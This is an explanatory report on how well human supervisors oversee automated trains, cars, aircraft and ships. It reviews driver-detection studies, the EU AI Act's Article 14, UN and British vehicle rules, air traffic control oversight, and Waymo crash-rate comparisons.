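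The method may change. In June 2026, an EU committee discussed a draft mandate to review the common safety methods and make them clearer, according to the Swedish transport agency's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Transportstyrelsen, 2026).

### How well do drivers detect obstacles?

Assessors who use drivers as a standard must first measure how drivers perform. Tagiew and Balaji published data from ATO-Sense, a German research project in which 43 qualified drivers took part in two simulator studies. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside straight track about 800 metres ahead. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw a cube. The data contain 711 measurements of their reaction time and their distance from the cube.

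Neither the project's report nor the cleaned data give the number of cubes the drivers missed. If every driver had completed the planned routes and reacted to every cube, there would be 756 measurements, 45 more than the data contain. If all 45 were misses, the drivers missed 6%, but many probably were not. On one route, each of the eight cubes has measurements from exactly 23 of the 25 drivers, which looks more like two lost recordings than 16 separate misses. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving the number of misses from the raw data or running further experiments.

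Average reaction times can make drivers look better than they are if they exclude misses. Suppose drivers miss five of 100 cubes and react to the other 95 after four seconds on average. A detector that matches them on those 95 and finds the other five after 15 seconds averages 4.6 seconds, so it appears slower even though it missed nothing.

The drivers also expected cubes, and encountered up to eight in about half an hour. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, the same drivers would probably do worse in ordinary service. The simulators are still useful for comparing conditions, such as high and low contrast, because the researchers controlled when each cube appeared.

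In field experiments collected by Tagiew and Balaji, the typical detection distance by day was 240 metres for a person and 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket. At night it was less than 60 metres for either. In Japanese accident statistics, the median detection distance was 60 metres for fallen trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks. Accident statistics tend to leave out obstacles that drivers saw early enough to stop for, which may explain part of the difference. A company could make its system look better or worse by choosing which source to compare it with.

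### What accident records add

*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often drivers prevent collisions on a European regional network. Operators record collisions but rarely record obstacles for which a driver stopped in time. The researchers therefore assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves, so every obstacle in those conditions causes a recorded accident. They also assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions.

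Straight track in daylight accounted for 41.6% of train running but only 33.7% of the 611 usable accident records. The accident rate there was 28% lower than elsewhere (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the researchers attributed the difference to drivers avoiding accidents. They assumed that drivers avoid none in other conditions, so they estimated that drivers avoid about 12% of accidents overall (28% of 41.6%).

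That result changes considerably if drivers avoid even a few collisions at night and in curves:

| Collisions avoided at night and in curves | Avoided in good visibility | Avoided overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the study's assumption) | 28% | 12% |
| 10% | 36% | 21% |
| 20% | 43% | 29% |

Some collisions are probably avoidable. The study separated curved from straight track at a radius of 10 kilometres. On a curve of that radius, a driver's line of sight to an obstacle 500 metres ahead is never more than about three metres from the track. Slow trains can also stop within the range of their headlights.

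The other assumption could bias the result in the opposite direction. If obstacles were 40% more common at night and in curves, that alone would explain the difference in accident rates, and drivers might avoid none of the collisions. Wild animals are among the most frequent obstacles in the records, and drivers told Müller and Schmidt that deer are more likely to cross at night.

Lahneche and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions need testing. Four of the six work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low standard, which is another reason to check the calculation with independent data. The 12% figure would not meet the CSM-RA rule for explicit risk estimates, which says that minor changes in the assumptions should not significantly change the resulting requirements.

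### What a human benchmark can justify

Drivers avoid 12% of collisions, but they may see more than 12% of obstacles, because a driver can see an obstacle and still be unable to stop in time. With the emergency braking of 1 m/s² that Tagiew assumes, a driver who sees a person 240 metres away can stop only from below about 79 km/h, even with no delay. At 60 metres, the limit is 39 km/h. The 12% figure therefore depends on speeds, brakes and sight lines as well as eyesight, so an assessor can't use it as a pass mark for detection.

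The share of collisions avoided does not include the benefit of braking or sounding the horn too late to prevent a collision. A system that avoided the same share as the driver but did nothing in the remaining cases would be worse than the driver.

A benchmark can support the claim that a system detects certain obstacles at least as early as drivers do under stated conditions. To support that claim, the assessor should test drivers and the system on the same scenes and count the obstacles that each never detects. Results from straight track in daylight would support approval only for those conditions, and only for obstacle detection, not the driver's other tasks.

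A perception system can perform as well as a driver on average but make different errors. For example, it might detect most people earlier than a driver does but repeatedly miss people who are lying down. A fault in shared software affects every train that runs it, whereas a driver's weakness affects only the train they are driving. Assessors should therefore compare results for each type of obstacle and set a minimum standard for each, even when the system performs better than the driver overall.

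## What do the rules ask of human overseers, and can people do it?

Most rules name a supervisor and list what that person should understand, notice or be able to stop, without requiring anyone to measure how often supervisors succeed. An assessor can require a detector to find 99% of the people near a track, but lawmakers rarely set a comparable standard for the person supervising it.

### The EU's AI Act

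Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the amended wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt. The company that supplies the system must also enable them "to remain aware" that they may rely on it too much.

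Awareness may not help much, since more than a quarter of the drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an object despite being warned about the car's limits. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does too little about the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance.

Article 14 does not apply directly to most vehicles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by the EU's main laws on motor vehicles, railways, aviation and marine equipment, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws, but it is free to adapt those requirements. Recreational boats are an exception, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists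 them among the products to which the Act can apply in full. Article 14 could therefore cover collision-avoidance software on a yacht but not on a cargo ship.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The exemption for cars and trains does not expire, so Article 14 still won't apply to them after the later date. The duty to take the requirements into account in sector law has applied since the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also extended that duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

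The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. AI that a company intends only for convenience or user assistance no longer counts as having a safety function. But a component still qualifies if its failure endangers people, so a carmaker could not avoid the definition just by calling automatic steering a convenience.

### UN rules for cars

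UN Regulation 171 is clearer about the duties of a driver who uses partial automation. Its introduction, published on EUR-Lex, states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both their surroundings and the system's performance. The research on long watches suggests few people could do this for a whole journey.

Regulators are considering a proposal from April 2026 that would let cars omit prompts to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. Norway's delegate welcomed stronger driver monitoring in another set of amendments but had reservations about extending hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. The delegate thought these changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Holding the wheel made no clear difference in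 the Volvo experiments, so the more serious risk may be that hands-off designs lead drivers to think they no longer need to supervise the car.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, normally requires a Level 3 car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop by itself.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first of their kind. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. People may still take over on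 request or intervene remotely, and draft guidance on the rules covers both roles.

### Britain, the United States, aircraft and ships

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The law requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some will carry a "user-in-charge", who must take control when the vehicle signals them to. While the vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for most offences that arise from how it drives. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed company must detect and respond to problems. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

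The United States has no federal standard for how well a driver or remote assistant must detect failures. NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 to update its guidance on automated driving and is due to accept comments for a year, but the guidance is voluntary. California has gone further. Its 2018 rules for driverless testing required a licensed remote operator to monitor the vehicle and be able to talk to its passengers. Since July 2026, a state law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and has required a voice link between the car and remote staff for emergency workers to use.

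The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on AI that assists pilots and controllers or works with them as a team. EASA expects designers to give these people the information and controls they need to oversee the AI. The guidance does not yet cover more advanced automation that would take over most of their decisions.

At sea, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, with a mandatory version to follow in 2032. Its members had already agreed that every such ship must have a human master who can intervene, though he or she may be ashore. The existing collision regulations also require a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. A camera and microphone might replace the lookout's eyes and ears, but someone must decide whether they are good enough.

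| Rules | Who watches | What that person must detect | Who is responsible or liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person chosen by the organisation using the AI | Anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Supplier and user have duties under the Act; other laws govern compensation |
| UN Regulation 171 | The driver, constantly | Hazards and failures of the system | Driver is responsible for control; national law governs liability |
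| UN rules for driverless vehicles | The vehicle; manufacturer monitors the fleet | A takeover request, if the design includes one | Manufacturer must show safety; national law governs liability |
| UK Act | The vehicle | User-in-charge: a demand to take over; operating company: problems on journeys without one | Authorised company answers for the driving; insurer compensates victims first |
| US federal rules | No general standard | No general standard | Mostly state law |
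| California | Test driver in the car or remote staff | Problems that require intervention or help | Manufacturer receives traffic notices for driverless cars; courts decide compensation |
| EASA guidance | Pilot or controller | Wrong or unsafe AI output | Existing aviation law |
| IMO code | Master, on board or ashore | Situations that require intervention | Master is responsible for the ship; national law and treaties govern liability |

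Courts may divide liability differently from the roles in the table. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged its test driver, although the NTSB criticised both. In a civil case over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, a jury in August 2025 assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, who had been using Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla. A driver's duty to supervise therefore doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer from liability.

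### Do oversight rules make unsafe systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm because officials can cite the overseer to justify adopting an algorithm they should have rejected. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his alternative, "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting either.

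*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a related complaint about the oversight of AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks in many steps. The paper says that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people realistically can do it.

Green studied government decisions, but his argument applies to any vehicle that is acceptable only because somebody supervises it. Suppose a car would fail 100 times over some distance, each failure would cause a crash unless the driver caught it, and a regulator would tolerate ten crashes. The car is acceptable only if drivers catch at least 90 of the failures. If the regulator approves the car and drivers catch only 75, there are 25 crashes, and the regulator should have rejected it. The drivers still prevented 75 crashes, so Green's argument is a reason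 to doubt the approval, not to tell drivers to stop watching.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and intentions that fit the role. A driver using partial automation has a brake pedal but may have too little time to use it. The driver can see the road but cannot tell what the car has missed. Long, uneventful journeys weaken self-control, and a driver who switches on the automation to read messages lacks the right intentions.

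These conditions make it easier to test whether Green's general objection applies in a particular case. They don't refute it, because a system can meet none of the four and still have a named overseer. Regulators would need to demand evidence that a system meets them.

The signal-detection account by Langer and colleagues suggests that this evidence should include counts of needless interventions as well as of the failures that overseers catch. Otherwise, a regulator could mistake a greater readiness to intervene for better judgement.

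In the example above, drivers had to catch 90% of failures. By the rule of three, a test could support that figure with about 30 staged failures if the drivers caught them all. Each failure would need a different driver, because people who have just experienced one are likely to expect another. But if drivers really caught only 90% of failures, they would have just a 4% chance of catching all 30, so the manufacturer would want either better drivers or a larger test that allows some misses.

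### Air traffic control

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into a framework for designing oversight. They ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they are able to act and have an effective action available. One of their examples is air traffic control, where AI predicts traffic and aircraft paths, warns of conflicts and recommends ways to resolve them.

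The table sets their account of controllers beside the evidence on drivers who use partial automation.

| Condition | Air traffic controller | Driver using partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Radar and other records to compare with the AI's predictions | A view of the road, but often no sign of what the car has missed |
| Overseer notices it | Constant involvement helps; heavy workload hinders | Attention wanders when the car seems to cope |
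| Overseer interprets it correctly | Training covers likely failures, but some alerts are false | Many drivers expect the car to brake |
| Overseer can act | May override the AI or disable a faulty tool | Can brake or steer, if ready |
| Action can work in time | Some traffic predictions look 20 to 30 minutes ahead | Often a second or less |

Controllers have two advantages that better training could not give drivers. They are doing the job themselves, so accepting or rejecting each recommendation is part of their ordinary work. They can also ask a pilot, a colleague or a supervisor for help before they decide.

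The framework adds two slower kinds of oversight. Engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns in the AI's errors and can have developers retrain it. Compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules and can suspend a system. Both groups have good records because control centres log every action controllers take, as well as errors that cause no incident. Those logs can provide data on successful interventions, which are missing from car crash files.

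Gaube and colleagues also warn that a recommendation may resolve one conflict and create another, that controllers and supervisors may each think the other is responsible, and that a busy controller may have no time to check. Filling in the framework's template can reveal these problems, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether controllers caught more errors as a result. Metzger and Parasuraman's results with an imperfect aid are a reason for caution.

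The usual tests before a change can also miss rare failures. Gaube and colleagues write that changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident. Four weeks of continuous running is 672 hours. By the rule of three, an incident-free run of that length rules out only failures more frequent than about one in 224 hours.

### Keep the supervisor or remove the task?

Those who want to keep a human supervisor can point out that people and machines make different mistakes, so even an inattentive supervisor prevents some crashes. If supervisors catch a share H of dangerous failures and cause no crashes themselves, removing them multiplies the number of crashes by

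1 / (1 − H)

If supervisors keep 75% of dangerous failures from becoming crashes (H = 75%), removing the supervisors quadruples crashes unless engineers make those failures four times rarer. If H is 97.5%, they must become 40 times rarer. The better the supervisors are, the more the vehicle must improve before a company can safely remove them.

The opposing view is that people are bad at continuous supervision, so engineers should stop designing vehicles that depend on it. The vehicle should handle hazards itself and, when it can't continue, stop safely without waiting for anyone. People can then answer specific questions, deal with the aftermath and study the fleet's errors. This approach also places responsibility on the company that can change the software. British law follows this approach for vehicles it classes as self-driving, while UN Regulation 171 keeps the driver as supervisor.

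A safe stop helps only if the vehicle detects the problem and can stop without creating another. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software misinterpreted the collision and did not detect that she was under the car. It relied on this faulty perception when it then tried to pull over for safety, and it dragged her about six metres.

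Stopping is also easier for some vehicles than for others. A train can usually stop on its track, though passengers may be stranded in a tunnel. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a ship without power can drift onto rocks. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. A study published by EASA in 2025 concluded that flights with only one pilot at the controls during cruise could not yet be shown to be as safe as those with two.

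Whether to rely on a person or a machine seems to depend more on the time available than on any general preference for either. A controller who has minutes to question a prediction can add protection, but a driver who has one second to notice a pedestrian the system missed usually can't. On ordinary roads, the stronger case is therefore for making the vehicle responsible for such hazards. Today's partially automated cars still need drivers, because their manufacturers designed them to be supervised.

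### What the crash rates show

Waymo has produced most of the evidence on driverless crash rates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for or with the company, compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and used human crash rates for the same cities and types of road.

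Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

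Insurance claims point the same way. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, analysed 25.3 million miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*

| Liability claims | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Two injury claims are few, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true average for that distance were above 6.3 claims, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be less than 5%. The reduction is therefore probably at least 76%, assuming the human benchmark is right.

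The benchmark is the hardest part to check because police records omit many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how often human drivers crash. Waymo supplied its own mileage, though outsiders can examine the crash reports. The data, which cover 56.7 million miles, end in January 2025, before the company opened motorway rides to the public, and its software has changed since.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than the American average of the time. That is nearly five times the distance in Waymo's study. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that harms nobody, such as passing the school bus in Austin.

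These studies support the claim that Waymo's whole service, including its remote assistants, has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where it operated. They don't test whether a supervisor in the car would have made it safer still. To test that, Waymo could replay its driverless cars' crashes and near misses in a simulator, with attentive and inattentive supervisors, and count how many crashes each group prevents and how many new ones it causes by intervening.
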